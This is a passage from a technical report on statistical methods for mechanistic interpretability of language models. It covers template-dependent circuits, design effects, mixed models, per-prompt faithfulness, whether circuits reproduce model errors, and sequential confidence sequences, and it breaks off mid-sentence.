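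Ignoring the templates makes the results look far too certain. With ten templates of 100 prompts each, the true standard error is 5.5 times s/√n. If the mean effect over all possible templates were zero, a test that treated the 1,000 prompts as independent would still give a significant result about 72 per cent of the time.

ρ depends on the component and the output measure, and few papers report it. In Miller's DROP example, correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, which means a design effect of about 9. With 16 questions per passage, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.5, though this ρ is for question scores, not patching effects. The same formula applies to topics. If Frank's eight pairs per topic had a ρ of 0.3, his 120 pairs would give about as much information as 39 independent pairs.

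### Circuits that change with the template

The design effect describes templates that change the size of a component's effect, but templates can also change which components matter. To test this, Wu and colleagues used their scoring method, CEAP, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written in different templates. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject-verb agreement (SVA), indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than.

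The SVA prompts come from 30 templates. The IOI prompts come from 14, made from seven sentence frames with the two names in either order. Greater-Than has only one sentence frame, and its templates seem to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. In most cases, Wu and colleagues chose a circuit size at which the circuits deviated from the full model's behaviour by less than 20 per cent on average. They then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of prompts.

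For GPT-2 small on SVA, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, and a two-dimensional map of the edge rankings showed the same grouping. Circuits also depended on the template in the other models and tasks, though the IOI result for GPT-2 small needs more caution because even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model, missed the 20 per cent target.

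The two SVA groups may result from the position of the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the model can choose the verb without moving information between positions. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention has to carry the information from the start of the sentence. Méloux and colleagues used SVA prompts that end in the noun and, for GPT-2 small, mostly found a circuit with a single edge from input to output, which fits this explanation. Sorting the per-prompt circuits by noun position would test this.

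Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits of these two prompts. They label the example IOI in the table caption, but the prompts and the text show that the task is SVA. Sample 93 is the prompt about senators, and its corrupted version begins "The senator likes". Sample 858 is the prompt about teachers, and its corrupted version ends in "parents". The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

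| Score | Sample 93 (senators) | Sample 858 (teachers) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean prompt | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Its own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other sample's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share 164 edges. Sample 858's circuit works fairly well on sample 93, but with sample 93's circuit, the model scores the wrong verb form higher on sample 858. Wu and colleagues describe the intended direction as plural for both samples, although "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb. If the table gives the prompts correctly, the wrong answer was the plural.

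The negative score alone doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. During a circuit run, every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit carried no signal, the model would therefore give the same answer as it does to "The teachers the parents", and that answer should favour plural verbs and score below zero. To show an active push towards the wrong answer, the score has to be lower than the full model's score on the corrupted prompt, which the paper doesn't report for this pair. The example is also only one of 499,500 possible pairs, and the paper doesn't indicate how typical it is.

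### The same heads with different signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also finds that circuits depend on the template, using a different tracing method. The paper introduces ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run of the model without patching. For each attention head that attends to a particular token, ACC++ looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending to that token. It then repeats the search for the heads that sent those signals.

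Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, then clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index). The prompts were balanced over 15 wordings and two name orders, ABBA (recipient named first) and BABA (recipient named second). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording.

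Hierarchical clustering produces groups from any data, so finding clusters is weak evidence. The match between the clusters and the labels the experimenters assigned beforehand is more convincing. Using another method, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences in mechanism between the name orders in GPT-2 small, and noted that earlier studies had not distinguished the two.

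The two name orders use many of the same heads. Head L9.H9, which copies the right name to the output, appears in both circuits but receives very different input signals. In BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair. That cue is no use in ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first, and L9.H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

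The measured overlap therefore depends on what counts as an element of the circuit. Suppose two circuits each have ten connections and share eight of them, but only four of the shared connections carry the same signal. Counting connections gives a Jaccard index of 8/12 = 0.67, while counting connections together with their signals gives 4/16 = 0.25. Franco and colleagues used the stricter measure for clustering.

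Translation adds another level of clustering. In the multilingual model mGPT, IOI circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. An experimenter who translates ten templates into four languages therefore shouldn't count the 40 versions as independent templates.

### Why paraphrased datasets can still agree

These results seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits from paraphrased datasets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799. But only one of their paraphrase runs, GPT-2 small on IOI, uses a model and task for which Wu and colleagues compared per-prompt circuits. Its index was 0.89. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for SVA, the task where the near-zero overlap occurred.

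Averaging over a dataset could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose half of the prompts use one circuit and the other half use a circuit that shares no edges with it. Two prompts drawn at random then have an average Jaccard index of 0.5. But two large datasets with the same mix of prompts have nearly the same average edge scores, so their circuits can be almost identical. Paraphrasing would lower the overlap only if it changed the mix. Méloux and colleagues don't explain how they made the paraphrases, so it isn't clear whether a paraphrase could switch a prompt from one circuit to the other.

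A circuit averaged over templates may also fail to describe any single template. Suppose edge A has an effect of 2 in half of the templates and 0 in the rest, edge B has the reverse pattern, and edge C has an effect of 0.9 in every template. A search for the two edges with the largest average effects returns A and B, although no template uses both.

Circuit size is another possible explanation. Most of the circuits whose sizes Méloux and colleagues report have between 1 and 33 edges, although they don't give sizes for the paraphrase runs. The per-prompt circuits of Wu and colleagues can have hundreds or thousands of edges. If two 700-edge circuits shared only their 20 strongest edges, their Jaccard index would be 20/1,380 = 0.014. Large circuits can therefore have near-zero overlap even if every template uses the same small core.

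However, small size can't fully explain the 0.799, because the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues came from the same search procedure and had a mean index of only 0.561. Averaging seems more likely to explain the agreement between paraphrased datasets, but neither study tests this. A direct test would fix the circuit size at about 20 edges and compare datasets that share templates with datasets that don't.

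Training a model to use fewer connections doesn't clearly remove the dependence on templates. Wu and colleagues tested models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. On one task, closing a string with the matching quotation mark, the mean overlap between circuits from different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the sparser models may reuse the same few connections across tasks. The overlaps between templates are also far above the 0.03 expected for random circuits of that size, so how much the template matters varies considerably between models and tasks.

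### Clark's argument about language materials

Clark's 1973 paper on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy described the same problem in psychology experiments where many people respond to the same list of words. The usual analysis allowed for differences between people but not between words. If one word is unusually easy, every participant responds to it quickly, and recruiting more participants doesn't average this out. Similarly, adding more fillers to the same ten templates doesn't average out the effects of those templates.

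Clark proposed statistics that allow for both kinds of variation. Let F₁ be the test statistic from an analysis that generalises over people, and F₂ the one from an analysis that generalises over words. His min F′ combines them:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

With F₁ = 12 and F₂ = 4, this gives 3. The result is always smaller than either statistic, so a strong result over people can't compensate for a weak one over words. Many researchers instead required both F₁ and F₂ to be significant. A simulation study, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), found that this rule doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

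Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that researchers should model language materials as random, just as they do participants, because there are too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to include more than a sample. They recommend models with crossed random effects, in which every participant can respond to every word, and participants and words each contribute their own variation.

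Matching can reduce the problem. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers often misapply Clark's critique, and that the ordinary analysis over participants is correct when the experimenter has matched the words between conditions. Ablation experiments have a form of matching, because subtracting the normal run from the patched run removes a template's general difficulty. But the subtraction doesn't remove the variation in the effect itself between templates, which is what τ² measures.

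### A mixed model with a template term

A mixed model estimates the variation between templates and within them together. For item i in template j, the per-item effect is

yᵢⱼ = μ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the mean effect over all templates, tⱼ is template j's departure from it, with variance τ², and eᵢⱼ is the item's departure from its template's mean, with variance σ². The model treats the templates as a random sample, so the standard error of μ includes the uncertainty about templates that nobody wrote.

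In an invented example, five templates with 20 items each have mean effects of 1.4, 1.1, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.7. These means average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.34. When every template has the same number of items, the mixed model gives the same standard error as treating the template means as the data, which is 0.34/√5 = 0.15. With five means, the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.58 to 1.42. If the standard deviation within templates is 0.42, treating the 100 items as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 0.90 to 1.10.

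The same data give an estimate of ρ for planning the next experiment. Part of the variance between template means comes from having only 20 items per template. Subtracting that part gives an estimate of τ² of 0.115 − 0.42²/20 = 0.106. Dividing by the total variance gives ρ = 0.106/(0.106 + 0.176) = 0.38.

Prompts can share fillers as well as templates. If the same pair of names appears in every template, the names need their own term:

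yᵢⱼₖ = μ + tⱼ + fₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

where fₖ is the departure for name pair k. Templates and name pairs are then crossed, like people and words. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) deals with shared names when it divides 60,000 IOI prompts into a training set and a validation set. All prompts with the same two names go into the same set, which leaves 42,584 for training and 17,416 for validation. This tests whether a circuit works for new pairs of names, but testing it on new templates would require a separate split by template. The paper studies the model's errors, and the validation set contains only 177 of them. If several come from the same pair of names, they are worth fewer than 177 independent errors.

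### Redrawing whole templates

The template-level bootstrap is simpler. The experimenter redraws whole templates, each with all 20 of its items, instead of single prompts. In the example this gives a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.05 from redrawing single prompts. The experimenter doesn't need to resample items within each template as well, because the template means already include the noise from item sampling.

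The experimenter can also redraw the templates repeatedly and run the whole circuit search on each set. Redrawing individual prompts from a large dataset hardly changes the mix of templates, so circuits can look stable even if they depend on the particular templates chosen.

Neither method is reliable with few templates. The table shows roughly what share of 95 per cent bootstrap intervals would contain the true mean, and what range of true standard deviations between template means is compatible with an estimate of 1. Both calculations assume that the template means are normally distributed.

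| Templates | Intervals containing the true mean | Range for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 93% | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

A mixed model can correct the interval for the mean by using the t distribution, but it can't make the estimated spread between templates more precise. With five templates of three items each and a true ρ of 0.3, the estimated between-template variance τ² would be zero in about one experiment in five, and the model would then treat the items as independent. Five templates are also too few to show whether the effects follow a bell curve or fall into two separate groups. With fewer than about ten templates, it is better to report every template's mean alongside the interval.

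### One circuit per template, or an average over more templates

Researchers disagree about what to do when circuits depend on the template. According to Wu and colleagues, Franco and colleagues proposed finding circuits at the level of templates rather than tasks. Franco and colleagues represent each cluster of circuits by the one with the smallest average distance to the others, which avoids blending different mechanisms. This works well for GPT-2 small on IOI, where two circuits cover the two name orders.

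Estimating each template separately takes more prompts when there are many templates, as with Pythia-160M. With a standard deviation of 0.42 within templates and a mean effect of 1.0, estimating one edge to within 10 per cent takes 68 prompts per template. Separate estimates for the 30 SVA templates would take about 2,040 prompts and would provide no information about a 31st template.

The alternative is to write more templates and report the average together with the spread between them. This suits a claim about the task as a whole, and it follows Clark's reasoning. The spread matters because an interval for the mean says little about any one template. In the five-template example, the interval for the mean was 0.58 to 1.42, but a 95 per cent prediction interval for the mean of a new template with 20 items is

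1.0 ± 2.78 × 0.34 × √(1 + 1/5)

or about −0.03 to 2.03. The component clearly matters on average, but it might have no effect in the next template. Writing more templates would narrow the interval for the mean much more than this one, because the differences between templates are real.

Wu and colleagues doubt that either approach can produce a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every template. They see the dependence on templates as a shortcoming of current models and of the way people define tasks. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A task's circuit is then consistent by definition, so defining tasks this way is useful only if an experimenter can tell from the text which prompts belong to the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

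Whichever approach the experimenter takes, keeping some templates out of the circuit search directly tests how well the result extends to new templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tested the published IOI circuit on altered prompt formats, noted that few earlier studies had run similar tests and that those tests were often limited. The strength of the conclusion depends on how many templates are held out. If a circuit works on all eight of eight randomly chosen new templates, the exact interval still includes a failure rate of up to 37 per cent across such templates, even with 1,000 prompts per template.

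## When the average hides the result: per-prompt faithfulness and cancelling effects

Suppose an experimenter ablates two components on the same 120 prompts and finds that each changes the logit difference by 0.1 on average. The first component has an effect of exactly 0.1 on every prompt. The second has an effect of 0.4 on 30 prompts and none on the other 90. (These numbers are invented, and calculations below without a named source were made for this reference.)

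The first component contributes a little on every prompt, while the second matters only on 30 prompts, a quarter of the total. The next step is to find out what those 30 have in common. If the model's normal logit difference is 0.3 on every prompt, removing the first component changes no answers, but removing the second changes the answers to those 30.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal this pattern. The second component's effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from 0.07 to 0.13. Normally distributed effects with the same mean and standard deviation would give the same interval, although about 28 per cent of them would be negative.

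A histogram shows the difference, as does a plot of the 120 effects in order of size, which is a flat line for the first component and a step for the second. A box plot is less reliable because the second component's upper quartile falls between the 90th and 91st values, so different software can place it anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Plotting each effect against a property of the prompt, such as its topic, can then help identify the 30 prompts with the larger effect.

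### Faithfulness from prompt to prompt

Averages can hide the same kind of variation in tests of whole circuits. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test on three published circuits. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

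| Circuit | Model | Original replacement value | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (IOI) | GPT-2 small | Average over prompts with three different names | Logit difference recovered |
| Docstring | Four-layer model with attention only | Activation from another prompt | Share of correct predictions |
| Sports players | Pythia-2.8B | Activation from another prompt | Share of correct predictions |

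In the docstring task, the model predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. In the sports task, it recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball.

For IOI, the score on one prompt is

recovery = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

A recovery above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. If the full model is right, a negative recovery means the circuit favours the wrong name.

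"Interpretability in the Wild" reported a recovery of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit. The experiment ablated whole attention heads, distinguished between token positions, and took each average over about seven prompts per template. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the recovery, to a median well above 100 per cent when they kept token positions separate. Recovery fell when they ablated at every position. It also fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, though this difference was statistically significant only for heads. Recovery was higher when the repeated name came first, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average.

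Even with the method fixed, recovery varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 87 and an interquartile range of 50, the standard deviation would be 37. About one prompt in a hundred would then score below zero, and practically none would reach even 400 per cent. The extreme scores therefore need a separate explanation.

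Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have similar faithfulness on every prompt. Otherwise, a good average may only mean that very high scores balance very low ones. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

The probability that the docstring circuit gave the right answer also varied widely between prompts. On the sports task, the result depended heavily on the replacement value. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with an average, accuracy was about 33 per cent, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they used activations from another prompt, accuracy was zero, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero with these replacements. They add that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model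 recalls the sport, not a complete circuit.

### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

The 87 per cent for IOI is a ratio of means, the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher values when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. An average of ratios can be distorted by a denominator close to zero, as with Frank's prompt pairs. A ratio of means can also hide variation between prompts, as an invented example with four prompts shows.

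| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Shortfall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 0.60 | 85% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.60 | 1,300% |
| Mean | 3.01 | 2.81 | 0.20 | 391% |

The mean of the ratios is 391 per cent, almost entirely because of prompt 4, while the ratio of the means is 2.81/3.01 = 93 per cent. Yet the circuit is no further from the full model on prompt 4 than on prompt 2.

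Adding prompts may not stabilize the mean ratio. If the full model's logit difference can fall anywhere around zero, and the circuit's doesn't shrink along with it, the ratio has no finite population mean. The sample average then never settles, because a prompt with an even smaller denominator can always turn up, and the standard error formula s/√n doesn't apply.

The ratio of means avoids this problem but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table, the circuit's excess on prompt 4 offsets its shortfall on prompt 2. The error is 7 per cent by the ratio of means, but the average absolute gap is 0.5, or 17 per cent of the full model's mean. More extremely, a circuit with logit differences of 6 and 2 on two prompts would score 100 per cent against a full model with 4 on both. Dividing the mean absolute gap by the full model's mean absolute logit difference avoids both problems.

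### The case that the variation is benign

Wu and colleagues argue that most of the variation between prompts comes from how people define the metric. They define the full model's behaviour on a matched pair as the change in its output between the corrupted and clean prompts. Unfaithfulness is then

|circuit's output − full model's output| / |full model's behaviour|

with both outputs taken on the clean prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0.

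The scores might vary because a circuit averaged over many prompts suits some of them better than others. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, but the scores still varied. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement (SVA), they used prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" and circuits of about 826 edges. Unfaithfulness was low for most prompts but about 20 for one, sample 78.

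With a behaviour of only 0.005, a gap of 0.1 between the two outputs would produce such a score. Single-prompt scores also change erratically with circuit size. Sample 78, for example, had a score of 0.267 with 31 edges and a score of about 80 at one of the larger sizes. A small circuit can match the full model on one prompt by coincidence, so Wu and colleagues also use a "pessimistic" score, the worst value at a given size or any larger one.

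They then calculated rank correlations across prompts and found that pessimistic unfaithfulness was higher where the behaviour was smaller. This is weak evidence on its own, because the score divides the absolute gap between circuit and model by the behaviour. A smaller behaviour would therefore give a higher score even if the gap were unrelated to it.

Their second correlation is more informative. The absolute gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller on prompts where the behaviour was smaller, so the prompts with the worst scores were generally not the ones with the largest gaps.

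However, the gap shrank more slowly than the behaviour, which Wu and colleagues attribute to what they call selective contribution scaling. On prompts where the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor edges contribute about the same. In an invented example, the edges in the circuit contribute 4.5 on a strong prompt and the omitted edges contribute 0.5, so the circuit misses 10 per cent of the behaviour. On a weak prompt, each group contributes 0.2, so the circuit misses 50 per cent, although the absolute gap has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

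To test this, they ranked each prompt's edges by absolute score and calculated the score-weighted average rank. If three edges hold 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the total score, the average rank is 1.4. If they hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent, it is 1.9, and a circuit containing only the top edge misses more of the total score. Prompts with smaller behaviour tended to have a higher average rank. A higher average rank was associated with a smaller share of the total score inside the circuit, which was in turn associated with higher unfaithfulness.

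These trends generally held for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on SVA, IOI and Greater-Than. Many of the correlations weren't significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates where nearly every circuit was already faithful. On Greater-Than, the absolute gap first rose with the behaviour and then fell, so they calculated that correlation from only the lower 70 per cent of each template's range. Because they chose this cut after seeing the data, the evidence from Greater-Than is weaker.

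Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a circuit by the ratio of means, because it penalises the circuit less on prompts where the model's behaviour is small.

### What small denominators don't explain

Small denominators convincingly explain scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, but they explain less of the variation in the middle half of the prompts. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the circuit recovers 60 per cent of it, the circuit is 1.2 logits short, which is a real error on a prompt where the model clearly favours one answer. Wu and colleagues say they mainly aim to explain the extreme cases. They also tested automatically discovered circuits, not the hand-built IOI circuit, and divided by the change from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean logit difference.

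Selective contribution scaling also can't produce an unfaithfulness score of 20 by itself. If the edges' contributions add up, a score above 1 requires some of them to oppose others. When they all push the output in the same direction, the omitted edges account for at most the whole behaviour, so the unfaithfulness can't exceed 1. But if the retained edges contribute +2.1 and the omitted edges −2.0, for example, the behaviour is 0.1 and the unfaithfulness is 20.

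Sample 78 may therefore be a prompt where strong influences almost cancel. Alternatively, ablating so many edges at once may change the output in a way that the individual scores don't predict. The signs of the edge scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the analysis uses their absolute values.

Whether a small gap matters also depends on the claim. A gap of 0.6 has little effect on the average logit difference, but it can change the answer on a prompt where the model barely prefers one name. A circuit meant to explain individual answers has to be accurate on these prompts.

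### When signed effects cancel

A single component's effects can also cancel across prompts. Suppose an attention head always raises the logit of the first name in the text. Removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.5 when the correct name comes first and raises it by 0.5 when the correct name comes second. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean effect is zero even though the head changes the logit difference on every prompt, and adding more prompts in the same proportions only narrows the confidence interval around zero.

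This can affect circuit discovery too. EAP-IG ranks edges by their average scores, so an edge whose effects cancel gets an average near zero and drops out of the circuit.

If the experimenter knows which prompt property reverses the effect, it is best to report a separate mean for each group of prompts. Otherwise, the mean absolute effect can show that the intervention has an effect. Frank uses it to measure changes along a fixed direction inside the model, because signed effects cancel across his varied prompts. By this measure, the top MLP layers in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for head L17.H17.

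Like the averages in the median split, a mean absolute effect is above zero for almost any component, so it needs a baseline. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, their mean absolute value is about 0.80 times their standard deviation, or 0.399 for a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding a consistent effect of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.407. The measure therefore mostly reflects how much the effects vary, and using more prompts doesn't bring it closer to zero.

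The sign-flip test can't provide the baseline either. Reversing the sign of an effect leaves its absolute value unchanged, so every random draw gives the observed result. The baseline has to come from other interventions on the same prompts, such as replacing random heads or adding shuffled perturbations of the same size. For an MLP layer, it has to come from other MLP layers, because replacing a whole layer usually disturbs the model more than replacing one head.

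Another useful measure is the absolute value of the signed mean divided by the mean absolute effect. This ratio is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. For the eight losses in the first section's table, which include one reversal, the ratio is 8.0/8.4 = 0.95.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

A model's errors can reveal influences that an average misses. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* generated 100,000 IOI prompts for its main test, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. The study then compared the names chosen by four circuits with the full model's choices on those 884 prompts and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model answered correctly.

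Overall agreement would be almost useless here, because a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of the 100,000 prompts without reproducing any of the model's errors. The study therefore reports agreement separately for the two groups. The table gives the results when everything outside the circuit takes an average value.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement where model is right | Agreement where model is wrong |
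|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC removes each edge in turn and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep. The faithfulness score is a ratio of means, adjusted so that an empty circuit scores 0.

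The hand-built circuit looks almost perfect by this score, but it reproduces only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. Since there are only two names to choose from, it gives the right answer on the other 84.8 per cent of the prompts the model gets wrong.

One possible reason is that the model's errors tend to be close calls, where a small mismatch between the circuit and the model could change the answer. To check this, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* paired 805 of the errors with correct prompts on which the model preferred its answer by nearly the same margin. The hand-built circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of these correct prompts and 14.8 per cent of the errors. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9 and 42.4 per cent. Close calls therefore account for about a third of the difference in agreement for EAP-IG and very little of it for the hand-built circuit.

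The hand-built circuit may still be right about typical prompts. The model makes an error when something pushes it unusually far towards the wrong name. A circuit that includes only the usual influences will tend to give the right name on those prompts.

Reproducing the full model's errors is a demanding test. Suppose the logit differences of the circuit and the full model both follow bell curves with the same mean and spread. If the circuit reproduces 15 per cent of the errors, the correlation between the two sets of logit differences across prompts is about 0.55. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the circuit would reproduce only about 54 per cent. The ratio of means would be 100 per cent in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the correlation.

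The study also tested whether the missing influences could be added back. A search selected 63 additions to the hand-built circuit, each restoring one attention head at one kind of token position. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and agreed on 106 fewer correct prompts.

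Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors, and simply shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced 20 per cent, so the choice of additions clearly mattered. It is less certain how much the additions reduce agreement on correct prompts. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow.

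Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which should not matter for the task. In one test, giving the added heads information about the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. If some objects push the model towards the right name and others towards the wrong one, averaging over objects would hide much of this influence.

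Circuits don't always reproduce errors less often than correct answers. On the docstring task, where the model has 14 names to choose from and makes errors on 35 per cent of prompts, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers. The rarity of errors can't fully explain low agreement on them. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B gave wrong answers to 38 per cent of the prompts used to find a circuit, but a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges matched 80.3 per cent of the correct answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

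A small difference between the two figures isn't necessarily good. For the hand-built docstring circuit, changing the replacement value reduced the difference from 41 to 8 points, mainly by lowering agreement on correct prompts from 77 to 47 per cent. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore recommends reporting both figures and the number of prompts in each group.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per item, giving the prompt, its template and stratum, and the outputs with and without the intervention. For a ratio, the file should list the numerator and denominator separately. If it contains only recovery scores clipped to 0–100 per cent, readers can't see where the circuit reversed the answer or exceeded the full model. With the original outputs, they can plot the circuit's logit difference against the model's and calculate the correlation.

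The paper itself should report the share of items whose effect has the opposite sign to the mean. A reversal measured in logits is real for that item, but the share of reversals in the population is still uncertain. If 12 of 120 effects are reversed, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that share runs from 5.8 to 16.7 per cent. If none of the 120 are reversed, the interval still extends to about 3 per cent.

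Quantiles describe the rest of the distribution, and the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are a reasonable set. They are better than the minimum and maximum for comparing studies, because the lowest of 1,000 effects will usually be lower than the lowest of 100, even if the components are identical.

Estimating percentiles near the ends of the distribution takes more items than estimating the median. The second column of the table below gives the number of items needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the lowest part of the distribution. The last column gives the number needed to estimate the percentile with the stated precision in about 95 per cent of samples. The same numbers apply at the upper end. They assume independent items, so more are needed when prompts share a template.

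| Percentile | Items to include at least one below it | Precision of estimate | Items for that precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 29 | Between the true 6th and 14th | 217 |
| 5th | 59 | Between the true 3rd and 7th | 457 |
| 1st | 299 | Between the true 0.6th and 1.4th | 2,377 |

With 120 items, the 95 per cent interval for the 5th percentile runs from the second-lowest to the twelfth-lowest effect. The lowest observed effect is a poor guide to the worst case, because there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the 120 effects falls below the true 1st percentile.

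## Checking results as they arrive: the indirect-object circuit

The sample sizes in the earlier sections assume that the experimenter chooses n in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, someone testing a circuit may look after 100 prompts and again after 500, and then stop, continue or search for prompts where the circuit fails. An ordinary 95 per cent interval doesn't allow for these decisions. (Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.)

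Suppose a component has a true mean effect of zero, and the experimenter stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. A single look gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. Looking after 100 prompts and again after 500 raises this to about 9 per cent, ten equally spaced looks to 19 per cent, and a hundred to 37 per cent. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain. Stopping this way also exaggerates estimates of real effects, because the experiment tends to end when sampling error has inflated the estimate. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe the same problem in online A/B tests, where users watch the p-value as data arrive.

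If the experimenter plans exactly two looks at the data, a Bonferroni correction is enough. Each look uses a 97.5 per cent interval, which needs about 31 per cent more items to reach the same precision. For an unknown number of looks, the usual tool is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval at every sample size. The chance that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95 per cent, so the experimenter can stop at any time and for any reason.

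*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) applies confidence sequences to surveys and suggests three stopping rules. The experimenter can stop when the interval excludes zero, when it is narrow enough, or when both are true. The third rule avoids ending with an estimate that is barely significant and very imprecise.

Checking results as they arrive requires wider confidence intervals. A standard large-sample confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at the planned n, uses a multiplier of about 3.0 at that n instead of 1.96. The same precision then takes about 2.4 times as many items, so an edge with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 needs about 230 items instead of 97. Yet Molitor and colleagues report that sequential experiments often use over 25 per cent fewer items on average than fixed samples. This is possible because a fixed sample has to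 be large enough for the smallest effect of interest, while a sequential experiment can stop early if the effect is larger.

### A bound for any score between 0 and 1

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to ablation and patching. The experimenter first specifies a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of prompts and a distribution of interventions. The goal is to estimate the mean score over both distributions.

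The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. Asiaee compressed a layer of a small digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, then swapped hidden values between pairs of images in both the original and the compressed network. The two networks gave the same answer 98.4 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent, so neither figure is a general measure of the compressed network's fidelity.

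For a sample size fixed in advance, Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate the mean to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the experimenter needs

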